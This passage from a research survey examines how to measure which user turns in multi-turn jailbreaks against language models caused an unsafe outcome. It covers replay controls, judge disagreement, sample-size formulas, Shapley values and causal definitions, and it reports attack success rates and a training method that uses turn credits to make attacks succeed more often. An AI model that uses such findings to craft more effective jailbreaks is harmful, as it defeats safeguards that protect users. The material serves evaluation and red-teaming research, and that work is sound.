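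4. They replace one message or passage with neutral text, keep the other user messages, and have the target model write its replies again.
5. They compare the unsafe scores, using the thresholds already described: a fall of 0.40 for strong evidence, 0.25 for weak evidence, and a change below 0.15 for negative controls.

The unchanged replay in step 3 guards against variation in the model's output, which can occur even when the model always chooses the most probable next token. The software that runs the model may process several requests together, and small numerical differences between batches can change a token and then everything after it. The researchers use settings that prevent this and reject any baseline that still fails to match. Similarly, *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies failures of agents that use tools, re-executes every recorded action before changing anything and checks that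 the environment returns byte-for-byte identical observations.

Replays mean slightly different things for the two kinds of conversation. When a model wrote all the user messages in advance, they never depended on the replies, so keeping them fixed is realistic, and the fall in score is the total effect of the replacement for that script. In adaptive conversations, the attacker wrote the later messages in response to replies that the replay has overwritten, and might have written something else after seeing the new replies. Adaptive conversations make up 516 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations in the main dataset.

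The neutral texts come from short fixed lists. A passage may be replaced with "the general topic being discussed", and a whole message with "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?" The second replacement prompts the target model to restate the earlier conversation just before the remaining messages arrive. If an earlier turn contained material that the attack needed, the summary could repeat it and keep the final score high, making the replaced message look less important than it was. Near the start of a conversation, there may be nothing to summarise, so the request would be out of place.

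The size of the replaced text also matters. The held-out test set has 117 conversations with evidence at the level of whole messages. In 21 of them, replacing a whole message lowered the score enough to pass the test, but no single passage did. The message may have made the same point in several places, so that the point remained when one passage was replaced. But some of these labels are doubtful, because in 7 of the 21 conversations neither human annotator thought the outcome was unsafe.

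A message without a label in MTAG-Bench may still have been needed. Of the 5,850 annotated passages, 1,172 are supported by a replay, and 4,363 were either not validated or ignored. The labels cover only user messages, so a user message gets the label even when replacing it changes the outcome by changing one of the target model's replies, as in the baklava replay.

### Changing one fact and keeping the replies

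*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) combines a minimal edit with fixed earlier replies. Its benchmark covers everyday safety and contains no jailbreaks. The users have ordinary goals, such as cooking or parking, and the danger comes from something they said or showed earlier. The experiment shows how strongly a final answer can depend on one earlier fact, but it can't show how often a jailbreak depends on one turn.

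The researchers took 60 of their 195 cases and made two versions of each by editing one earlier user message. In one case, about a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, the user's vehicle is 2.26 metres high in the first version and 2.00 metres high in the second. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are identical in both versions. Four models answered each version three times, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also classified the answers. An answer counted as proceeding if it supported the user's plan, even with routine precautions, and as intervening if it stepped in because of the risk. Other answers asked for clarification or were unclear.

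| Model | Proceeded with the risk present | Proceeded with the risk cleared | Interventions that became proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 119 of 144 (82.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 126 of 174 (72.4%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 117 of 168 (69.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 130 of 157 (82.8%) |

The last column resembles the share of attack-critical turns. It gives the percentage of interventions that switched to proceeding once the risk was gone, which ranged from 69.6% to 82.8% across models. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have been cautious for a reason unrelated to the edited fact, or may have wanted more information before approving the plan.

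These percentages would probably differ if the researchers had deleted the vehicle's height. A model given only the clearance would have good reason to request the height, and that response would count as clarification. With 2.00 metres in the conversation, the model has enough information to determine that the vehicle fits.

Because the earlier replies stay the same, the experiment measures a direct effect. If a fixed reply mentioned a fact that the edit had changed, the model would see contradictory information. This could not happen in 30 of the 60 pairs, where the earlier replies were only neutral acknowledgements, so the comparison in those pairs measures a controlled direct effect in Pearl's sense. Clearing the risk still raised the rate of proceeding in those pairs by 56.7 to 65.6 percentage points, compared with 64.4 to 72.2 points across all 60.

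## Judging whether the outcome changed, and what it costs

A leave-one-turn-out label depends on the target model's reply and a judge's score of that reply. Either can differ on another run, so the verdict may change for reasons unrelated to the removed turn.

### Why one new reply is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant in the bake-sale conversation gives a nut-free baklava recipe 80% of the time, whether or not the user has asked about oven temperatures. An analyst removes that question and generates one new recipe. If the recipe contains nuts, which has a 20% chance of happening, the question looks attack-critical. If all four earlier turns are equally irrelevant, the chance that at least one of them looks critical is $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%.

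A single reply can also miss a real effect. If removing a turn lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 80% to 50%, one new reply will make the turn look redundant half the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 replies to each prompt at each setting. Most were safe, but every model sometimes failed, and the paper concludes that testing with few samples understates the risk. Likewise, a harmful reply may still be fairly likely after a removal, even if the one reply sampled was safe.

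Selection makes this worse, because analysts test dialogues that have already succeeded, and some of those succeeded by luck. Suppose half of a set of attacks work 90% of the time and the other half work 30% of the time. If each is run once, 60% succeed. If the analyst reruns only those successes, with nothing removed, 75% succeed again and 25% fail. An analyst who had removed a turn and run no control would wrongly attribute those failures to the removal.

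Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, give a formula that covers this case. If $p$ is an attack's chance of success on one attempt, the expected share of attacks that succeed $k$ times in a row is the average of $p^k$. The chance that a recorded success repeats is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

which is 0.45/0.60 in the example.

Dialogues that stop at the first success can be even more misleading. Suppose that the earlier turns have no effect and every reply has a 20% chance of being harmful. An attacker with five turns still succeeds 67% of the time because they have up to five chances. A fresh final reply is harmful only 20% of the time, so the test would label about 80% of the earlier turns critical, although none of them had any effect. This possibility deserves attention because Yang and colleagues found, as mentioned earlier, that some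 multi-turn attacks gain little more than repeated single-message attempts would.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much replies to single-message requests vary. Four models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The settings included four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks each token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single reply was one of the five.

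They may also be too optimistic for jailbreaks. The models refused most of Larsen's requests, and their answers varied more on the requests they fulfilled more often. A dialogue that has just produced a harmful answer probably resembles those less stable cases.

Larsen generally recommends at least three replies per request, and more at high temperatures. That advice is about finding the usual label for one prompt, whereas a leave-one-turn-out test has to compare how often the answer is harmful with and without the turn. In the oven-temperature example, taking the majority of three replies reduces the chance of a false critical label from 20% to about 10%. But if removing a turn lowered the chance of a harmful answer from 95% to 60%, the majority label would usually still be harmful, and the turn would look redundant.

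### What temperature zero fixes

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, as He and colleagues' target models do. This removes the deliberate randomness in the examples above, so replaying the full conversation should usually reproduce the original verdict.

But it may not reproduce the original text, because of the numerical differences between batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces these to rounding that varies because the software adds the same numbers in a different order depending on the batch. This can change the last digits and, when two tokens are nearly tied, which one is chosen. Setting a random seed doesn't solve this, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

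In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B at temperature 0 gave one reply to a prompt run alone and a different reply to the same prompt run in a batch of eight identical copies. The two replies first differed at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same reply as the prompt run alone. This example shows that batching can change a reply, but not how often it does.

Larsen's data cover two of the models that He and colleagues attacked. Over five runs at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced identical text for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differences in wording didn't affect the label, which changed for 5.1% of requests to the Llama model and 9.2% of requests to the Qwen model. At temperature 1, the label changed for 23.6% and 22.8% of requests, respectively.

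Users of a commercial service have less control over these conditions. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Someone who runs the model themselves can prevent the batching effect by using software that does the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size, as Subramanian and colleagues did when labelling their data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs this way, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%.

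Removing a turn changes the input, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same conversation may respond differently to an irrelevant change. The analyst has also selected conversations whose exact wording pushed the harm score over the threshold, so almost any edit might bring some of them back under it. At temperature 0, replaying the full conversation can't reveal this sensitivity to edits because it just repeats the original answer. The analyst needs a control that removes an equal amount of arbitrary text instead.

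### What happened when researchers removed arbitrary text

Subramanian and colleagues ran both kinds of control on the 182 unsafe conversations in their test set. They were evaluating MTAG-Probe, a model they had trained to locate the user's words that contributed to an unsafe outcome. They replayed each conversation in four versions:

- with nothing deleted;
- without the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest;
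- without the same number of randomly chosen words;
- without the same number of words chosen by SurfaceRisk, the method that looks for suspicious vocabulary.

Each replay started from the earliest user message that any of the deletions had changed. The researchers replayed all four versions with the same three random seeds and averaged the results for each conversation.

Two judges scored the replies, one that had helped build that part of the dataset and one, Gemma-4-31B-IT, that had not. With nothing deleted, the first judge found the final reply unsafe in 99 of the 182 conversations, and Gemma found it unsafe in 51.

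The fall from 182 to 99 reflects more than random variation. The original "unsafe" label covered the whole conversation, so the harm may have come before the final reply. Some labels were probably also wrong, since both human annotators judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in only 117 of the conversations. A test of the final reply that assumed all 182 attacks succeeded would have included many conversations with no harmful final reply to explain.

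The researchers therefore counted only conversations whose final reply was unsafe in the replay with nothing deleted. These are the percentages that became safe after each deletion:

| Words deleted | Dataset's own judge (99 conversations) | Gemma (51 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choices | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Random words | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| SurfaceRisk's choices | 33.5% | 39.9% |

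Removing the words MTAG-Probe chose made 84.3% of the final replies safe, but removing random words also made nearly half of them safe, so the choice of words doesn't explain the whole 84.3%. According to the first judge, MTAG-Probe's advantage over random deletion was 34.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24.2 to 45.5). This means that in at least about a third of cases, removing MTAG-Probe's choices changed the outcome when removing random words did not.

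Random deletion is an imperfect baseline. It sometimes removes words the attack needed, which makes a good method's advantage look smaller. It can also leave sentences that are hard for the target model to interpret. SurfaceRisk deleted just as many words and changed fewer outcomes, so the amount of text deleted can't be the only factor. Some of the 49.5% may also be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing replays with nothing deleted but different seeds would show how much.

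He et al. report no matched control for the 47.1% of turns they label attack-critical, so an unknown number of those labels may reflect only the gap or the notice. We can't use the 49.5% from Subramanian et al. to estimate that number, because they made random deletions throughout conversations that averaged nearly nine user messages, and the target model rewrote several replies. He et al. remove one turn from a much shorter dialogue and regenerate one reply.

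A suitable control for the test would keep the turn being tested and delete the same number of words at random from the other earlier turns. A second control would insert the notice without removing anything, to show whether the notice alone makes the target model more cautious. If random deletions changed the verdict in 20% of tests, for example, at least 27.1% of turns would still have an effect that random deletions didn't reproduce.

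### When judges disagree

The counts of 99 and 51 come from two judges reading replays of the same conversations. Generating more replies wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the judges have different thresholds for calling a reply unsafe. The choice of judge therefore affects both which attacks an analyst tests and which turns look critical. Deleting the turns MTAG-Probe chose had the same measured effect under both judges, although the effects could have differed.

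*MT-JailBench* shows how much attack success rates can depend on the judge. It compared five attack methods' success rates under their own judges with their rates when three judges all had to agree. Requiring agreement can only exclude successes, so some fall was inevitable, but the size of the fall ranged from 5 to 69 percentage points. On GPT-4o, FITD fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and CoA fell from 92.5% to 49.1%, which moved it from first place to third.

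Safety classifiers disagree about individual conversations too. Subramanian and colleagues ran Llama Guard and another classifier, ShieldGemma, on 8,057 harmful conversations from an outside dataset. The classifiers flagged 926 and 1,029 conversations, but only 255 were on both lists, or 15% of the 1,700 that at least one flagged. An analysis of critical turns based on one classifier would cover a largely different set of attacks from an analysis based on the other. He et al. cite Yang et al. for the argument that multi-turn evaluation can add judge errors.

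In a leave-one-turn-out test, counting a reply as harmful only when all three judges label it harmful makes the original success more credible. The same rule makes a finding that a turn was critical less credible, because a single dissenting judge is enough for the new reply to count as safe. A more cautious rule would call a turn critical only if all three judges label the original reply harmful and all three label the new one safe. Turns on which the judges disagree would remain undecided.

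A judge can also label identical replies inconsistently. In Larsen's data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the same reply five times at temperature 0 for 154 requests. For 9 of them, the judge gave the five identical replies mixed labels.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested a judge's consistency by asking it for repeated verdicts. When an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one to count as a success, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. They didn't fall when the judge's temperature was 0, so the judge's randomness accounted for the whole drop. With ten verdicts required, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the measured success rate of one multi-turn attack from 86% to 32%. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper describes its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

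He et al. avoid this kind of randomness by reading the probability of "Yes" directly from the judge instead of sampling a verdict. However, the judge can still make the same mistake every time. The researchers checked their overall attack success rates with two other judges, but the percentages of critical and redundant turns come from the HarmBench classifier alone.

### How many replies a comparison needs

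Once the analyst has chosen a judge and a control, they can calculate how many replies they need. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a harmful answer in the control and $p_2$ the chance without the turn. A standard approximation for the number of replies in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no difference, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 50%, the calculation is

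$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.16 + 0.25)}{0.30^2} \approx 36.$$

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 39. A five-turn attack has four earlier turns to test, and all four tests can share one control, so the analyst needs 5 × 36 = 180 replies.

Smaller effects take far more replies to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 291 replies per condition. Large effects can be detected with only a few. If four control replies are all harmful and four replies without the turn are all safe, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.029. An analyst could therefore start with a few replies per turn and generate more only for the unclear cases, using a stricter significance level to allow for the repeated checks.

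Testing four turns at the 5% level also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 20%. Dividing the level by four keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to 51 replies per condition, or 255 in all.

A handful of control replies gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate of harmful replies. If eight out of ten are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval, the kind Monteuuis and colleagues use, runs from 49% to 94%.

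These calculations assume that the replies vary independently. At temperature 0, 36 replies to the same input would be nearly identical and provide little more information than one. The analyst can raise the temperature, but the test then measures how often the model gives a harmful answer when it samples, rather than what it answers at temperature 0. The analyst can also keep the temperature at 0 and vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the notice that replaces the turn.

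If an analyst removes thousands of turns across many dialogues, one at a time, and samples one reply for each, the share of changed verdicts can precisely estimate how often removing a turn changes the outcome. But that share doesn't show which turns were necessary, because 47% could mean that 47% of turns were always necessary or that removing any turn had a 47% chance of changing the verdict.

### From one reply per turn to every subset

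The number of replies also depends on how much of the dialogue the target model writes again. If it regenerates only the final reply, a dialogue of $T$ turns needs $T-1$ new replies. If it regenerates every later reply, removing turn $t$ requires $T-t$ of them. The total is

$$(T-1) + (T-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

An analyst may also remove turns in combination, for instance to calculate Shapley values. Each of the $T-1$ earlier turns can be present or absent, which gives $2^{T-1}$ versions of the conversation, including the original.

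The table gives the number of replies for one attempt at each version, and for 36 attempts with controls:

| Procedure | One attempt, T = 5 | One attempt, T = 20 | 36 attempts with controls, T = 5 | 36 attempts with controls, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one turn, regenerate the final reply | 4 | 19 | 180 | 720 |
| Remove one turn, regenerate all later replies | 10 | 190 | 720 | 13,680 |
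| Remove every subset, regenerate the final reply | 16 | 524,288 | 576 | 18,874,368 |

The controls in the second row double the number of replies to rewrite. Removing the first turn of a 20-turn dialogue means rewriting 19 replies, but only one if the nineteenth is removed. Longer replays can drift further from the original, so each removal needs a control that starts from the same point. In the third row, the version with nothing removed is the control.

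In its 36-attempt form, the basic test needs 36 times as many replies as the original dialogue had, whatever the dialogue's length. Testing subsets of turns becomes impractical as dialogues get longer. The 16 versions of a five-turn dialogue are manageable, but a 20-turn dialogue would require millions of replies, which nobody is likely to generate to analyse a single conversation.

### The overhead that He and colleagues measured

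He and colleagues use the leave-one-turn-out test inside a training process that generates new dialogues at every step, and report very little overhead. With gpt-oss-20b as the target, their full method called the target model an average of 3.16 times per dialogue, compared with 3.08 for the baseline. In a separate comparison, adding only the test to the baseline increased the time per training step by 2.4%.

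One reason is that they generate only one new reply for each removed turn and no controls. They also skip most dialogues, because during training they test only successful attacks of at least three turns. In the baseline, the average dialogue lasted only 2.77 turns.

The dialogues also shortened to an average of 2.65 turns once training used the results of the test. That saved about 4% of the ordinary calls and offset some of the extra ones. The 2.4% is therefore the net change in time, and the test itself may add more than that. The comparison of 3.16 with 3.08 calls is also a net figure, since the full method includes other changes that affect the length of dialogues. Late in training, the full method made slightly fewer calls than the baseline, which He and colleagues attribute to more short successes.

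Their cost estimate is harder to reconcile with their definition of the test. They write that the test adds "roughly one extra target call" for each successful dialogue of at least three turns. But as defined, the test removes each non-final turn separately, as does the algorithm in their appendix, so a three-turn dialogue needs two extra calls and a five-turn dialogue needs four.

They may have meant an average over all dialogues, including those they didn't test, or they may have counted replies generated in parallel as one call. We can't tell which from the published averages. Suppose one dialogue in five qualified for the test, and each of those had four turns and needed three extra calls. The test would then add an average of 0.6 calls per dialogue across all dialogues, but the total could still rise by only 0.08 if the average dialogue became about half a turn shorter.

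An auditor examining a particular attack can't count on these savings, because the dialogue has already succeeded and may well have more than two turns.

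## When turns depend on one another

With enough replies and a good control, an analyst can find out reliably what happens when one turn is missing. Usually they want to know more than that, namely how much each turn contributed to the harm. The reasoning from removals to contributions has three premises:

1. Removing a turn shows what difference it makes when all the other turns are present.
2. A turn's contribution is the difference it makes to the outcome.
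3. A turn makes the same difference whichever other turns are present.

The last premise, that turns are independent, is the doubtful one. Without it, a turn can matter in one context and not in another, in which case it has no single contribution to measure. People write messages that refer to and build on earlier ones, so there is little reason to expect independence in a conversation.

In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all non-final turns. Let $v(S)$ be the harm score of the final reply when the dialogue contains only the turns in $S$, followed by the original final message. The credit of turn $t$ is then $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{t\})$. Independence means that each turn adds a fixed amount $a_i$ to the score:

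$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i.$$

If this holds, the credit of each turn equals its $a_i$, and the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole effect of the earlier conversation. An analyst can check the total by scoring the reply to one more version of the dialogue, containing only the final message. In the earlier example with invented scores, the original reply scored 0.96 and the four credits added up to 0.81. If the reply to the final message alone scored 0.15, the whole effect would also be 0.81, as expected if the turns are independent. If it scored 0.60, the whole effect would be only 0.36, less than half the sum of the credits.

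### Backup, conjunction, accumulation and cancellation

Suppose the user in the bake-sale conversation mentions the primary school in the first turn and a helper's child with a nut allergy in the third. Either message is enough to keep nuts out of the baklava, so the recipe stays nut-free if the analyst removes only one. Both turns therefore have a credit near zero and count as redundant, but the recipe contains walnuts if both are removed.

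Redundant turns therefore can't always be left out together. He et al. interpret the 52.9% of turns they found redundant as "contributing little to the final jailbreak", but some of those turns may have contributed a great deal and seemed redundant only because another turn could do the same job.

Conjunction has the opposite effect on credit. Suppose the user says in the first turn that the sale is at their workplace, and in the third that they teach at a primary school. The assistant needs both facts to work out that children will eat the baklava. Removing either turn lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.10, so each gets a credit of 0.86. The credits add up to 1.72, but the score can't fall by more than 0.96, so they can't be read as shares of the harm.

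Harm can also build up gradually over many turns. For example, if six earlier messages each hint at children, and an assistant leaves out nuts once it has read four such hints, then removing any one message still leaves five hints and doesn't change the response. Leave-one-turn-out analysis therefore marks all six turns as redundant.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same situation in an election. Someone who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. Their degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$ if $k$ other votes would have to change before the outcome depended on that one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each of the winner's voters a degree of 1 in the 6–5 vote and 1/6 in the 11–0 vote, because five others would have to switch sides first. In the conversation with six hints, two others would have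 to be removed before any one became critical, so each has a degree of 1/3. These degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares either.

Labels can miss accumulation even when the independence assumption holds. Suppose the original reply scores 0.98, the threshold is 0.90, and each of four earlier turns adds exactly 0.05 to the score. Removing any one turn leaves 0.93, so every turn is labelled redundant. Removing any two leaves 0.88, which counts as safe. All four credits are correct, but the labels don't show that the turns matter.

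Turns that work against the outcome cause a different problem. In another version of the conversation, the user mentions the school in the first turn, asks for walnuts in everything in the second, and writes "Ignore my last message" in the third. The user then requests baklava, and the recipe is nut-free. The analyst deletes one whole turn at a time:

- Without the first turn, the assistant has no reason to avoid nuts, and the baklava contains walnuts.
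- Without the second, "my last message" refers to the message about the school, so the assistant disregards it and uses walnuts.
- Without the third, the request for walnuts stands.

All three turns are critical, including the one that asked for the opposite result. But deleting the second and third turns together leaves only the message about the school, and the recipe is nut-free again, so that message would have been enough by itself.

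Backup can also hide turns that helped make an attack fail. If the target model refused twice, and either refusal alone would have led it to refuse again at the end, removing one doesn't change the outcome, so both turns count as neutral. The 94.1% of turns in failed attacks that were classed as neutral may therefore include some that helped prevent harm.

Subramanian and colleagues provide some evidence about how often harm has no single source. Both annotators considered 117 conversations in their test set at least partly unsafe. In 36 of these, no replacement of a single passage lowered the unsafe score enough to pass the researchers' test. Replacing a whole message passed in at most 14 of the 36, so no single replacement was enough in at least 22 conversations, or 19% of the 117. Backup or accumulation could explain these cases, but the harm may also have come from an untested message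 or from one of the target model's own replies.

The same researchers trained a version of their evidence-finding model that encoded each message independently. It was slightly better at detecting unsafe conversations but worse at finding the messages that mattered, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 50.6 instead of 61.9. This suggests that a message's importance depends on its context, though it doesn't show whether the messages' contributions are additive.

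### A case with backup and conjunction together

Backup and conjunction can occur in the same dialogue. Suppose the user sends three messages before requesting baklava:

- A says that the sale is at a primary school.
- B says that a child with a nut allergy will be there.
- C asks the assistant to adapt every recipe to the people who will eat it.

The assistant leaves out nuts only if it has been asked to adapt its recipes and has a reason to avoid nuts. The outcome therefore requires (A or B) and C. With a score of 1 for a nut-free recipe and 0 for any other, the eight possible versions of the conversation give these results:

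| Earlier turns present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| Only A, only B or only C | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Removing one turn at a time gives C a credit of 1 and A and B a credit of 0 each, so C is critical and A and B are redundant. But removing A and B together prevents the nut-free recipe, just as removing C does. C gets too much credit, and A and B get too little. These errors cancel, so the credits still add up to 1, the whole effect of the earlier conversation, and checking the total doesn't reveal the problem.

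The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with backup by measuring each turn in every possible context. It imagines adding the turns one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that each turn makes when it joins. The orders are only a device for averaging, and the turns keep their original places in the dialogue. With three turns there are six orders:

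| Order of adding | Turn that raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C makes the difference in four orders out of six, and A and B in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For $n$ turns, the general formula is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big].$$

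For A, the bracket is zero unless $S$ contains C and nothing else. The weight of that set is $1! \times 1!/3! = 1/6$.

Shapley values add up to the total effect and are equal for turns that affect the score in the same way, but they don't show how the turns combine. In the conversation with "Ignore my last message", the second turn raises the score from 0 to 1 in the two orders where it is added last. It lowers the score from 1 to 0 in the one order where it is added to the school message alone. Its Shapley value is therefore $(2-1)/6 = 1/6$. The third turn also gets 1/6, and the school message gets 2/3. A, B and C have the same three values, although they combine in a different way. An auditor who wants to know which turns to remove together needs the score of each version of the conversation as well as the Shapley values.

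In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate Shapley values for one speaker's utterances in harmless role-played conversations, such as negotiations. For each subset of utterances, they rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's responses to them, then have two models continue it to the end, twice. The number of subsets doubles with each added utterance, so they sample at most 200 per dialogue, favoring very small and very large ones. A five-turn jailbreak needs no sampling, because its four earlier turns give only 16 subsets. A limit of 200 would begin to matter at eight earlier turns, which give 256.

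### But-for causes and actual causes

The same problem arises in law and philosophy. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, then gives an example where it fails. Lightning strikes a dry forest, and an arsonist drops a lit match there. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down, so removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, and neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The lightning and the match correspond to two turns when the attack needs only one of them.

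Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of causation solves this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, a supposition about something else in the story. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) gives the example of a fire with two lit matches. The fire doesn't depend on the first match as things stand, but it does if we suppose that nobody lit the second.

Some contingencies would make almost anything a cause, so the account has to restrict them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows an analyst to hold other facts as they actually were, but not to change them. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

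- The event and the outcome both happened.
- For some set of other facts, possibly empty, changing the event while holding those facts as they were would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the event satisfies these conditions.

If the set of other facts is empty, this is the but-for test. In the forest fire example, changing only the lightning doesn't prevent the fire, whichever other facts are held fixed, but changing both the lightning and the match does. The two together are therefore the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself.

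The definition also covers the cases of preemption described earlier. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because no fact we could hold fixed makes the outcome depend on it.

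The earlier example with the children's stall has the same structure. The first turn was redundant when the analyst replayed the conversation without it, because the assistant then gave its warning about nuts later. The turn was critical when the analyst kept the recorded later reply, which contained no warning and corresponds to Billy's miss. By Halpern's definition, the first turn is an actual cause of the nut-free recipe even though it isn't a but-for cause.

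More generally, He and colleagues hold the later turns as they actually were. Apart from chance and artefacts of the edit, any turn that they find to be critical is an actual cause by this definition. The converse isn't true. Some actual causes show up only in a replay, and turns such as A and B are only parts of a cause. The different measures give these results for the conversation that requires (A or B) and C:

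| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit from removing one turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Modified definition | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

*What caused what?* (2017) argues that the modified definition arguably reverses the logic of the two forest fires. In that paper's account, the lightning and the match are a joint cause when the fire needs both. When either is enough, one or the other is the cause, and nothing settles which. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. The two sides disagree about which events to call causes, but they agree about which removals would have prevented the fire. An auditor can report those removals without choosing a definition.

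Finding every actual cause takes a lot of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm guaranteed to find them all. The computation it needs grows exponentially in the worst case, and the paper demonstrates it on models with up to 15 variables. The algorithm also requires equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Nobody has such equations for a language model's replies, so an analyst has to run the target model for each combination of turns.

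### How well the approximation holds up

He et al. write that multi-turn jailbreaks contain "strong interaction effects". They call their test an approximate and "directionally useful" proxy, and say it isn't intended to recover exact causal or Shapley-style contributions.

Their defence is that the credits proved useful. When their training process used the credits from the test instead of giving every turn the same credit, the average attack success rate rose from 72.37% to 77.45%. The rate rose in eight of the nine combinations of target model and test set and fell in one. This is reasonable evidence that the credits contain some information about which turns matter, but much weaker evidence that any particular credit is right. In the conversation with A, B and C, the test correctly ranks C first, and a training process could benefit from that even though A and B wrongly get no credit.

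They also take the shorter dialogues in that comparison as a sign of less redundancy. With their full method, however, dialogues averaged 3.18 turns, longer than in the baseline, and they attribute the extra length to more careful preparation. These results don't contradict each other, because the full method includes other changes. But if both shorter and longer dialogues count in favour of the method, length is weak evidence of whether the credits are accurate.

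A direct comparison with Shapley values would take few extra replies for dialogues as short as these. A three-turn dialogue has two earlier turns, each of which can be kept or removed, so it has only four versions. The researchers already have replies to the original and to the two versions with one turn missing, so they would need only one more, to the final message by itself. A five-turn dialogue would need 11 more replies than the basic test.

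### Removing early messages as a block

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, by Wei, Lee and Erichson, handles dependence differently, by removing early user messages as a block from the start of the dialogue. The researchers send the remaining user messages unchanged in a new conversation, with nothing to mark the missing ones, and the target model writes all its replies again. The effective horizon is the smallest number of most recent user messages that recovers the original score.

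Suppose that the original dialogue reached the score $v_j$ at turn $j$, and that the last $k$ user messages up to that turn score $\tilde v_{j,k}$ in the new conversation. With a tolerance $\epsilon$ for small falls, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k \in \{1,\dots,j\} : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}.$$

The horizon is undefined if no run of messages recovers the score, not even the full sequence. Dividing the horizon by $j$ gives a ratio that can be compared across dialogues of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message.

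In one of the paper's examples, a judge scores the replies in a five-turn attack 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the last message is sent alone in a new conversation, the reply scores 4. When the last two messages are sent, the score is 5, so the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. The final message depended on the one before it, but the replay scored 5 without the first three.

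The researchers measured successful attacks generated by two methods, X-Teaming and TROJail, on 200 harmful requests with a limit of five turns. Few five-turn X-Teaming attacks succeeded, so the researchers repeated the measurement of those attacks with 1,500 requests.

| Successful attacks | Average ratio |
|---|---|
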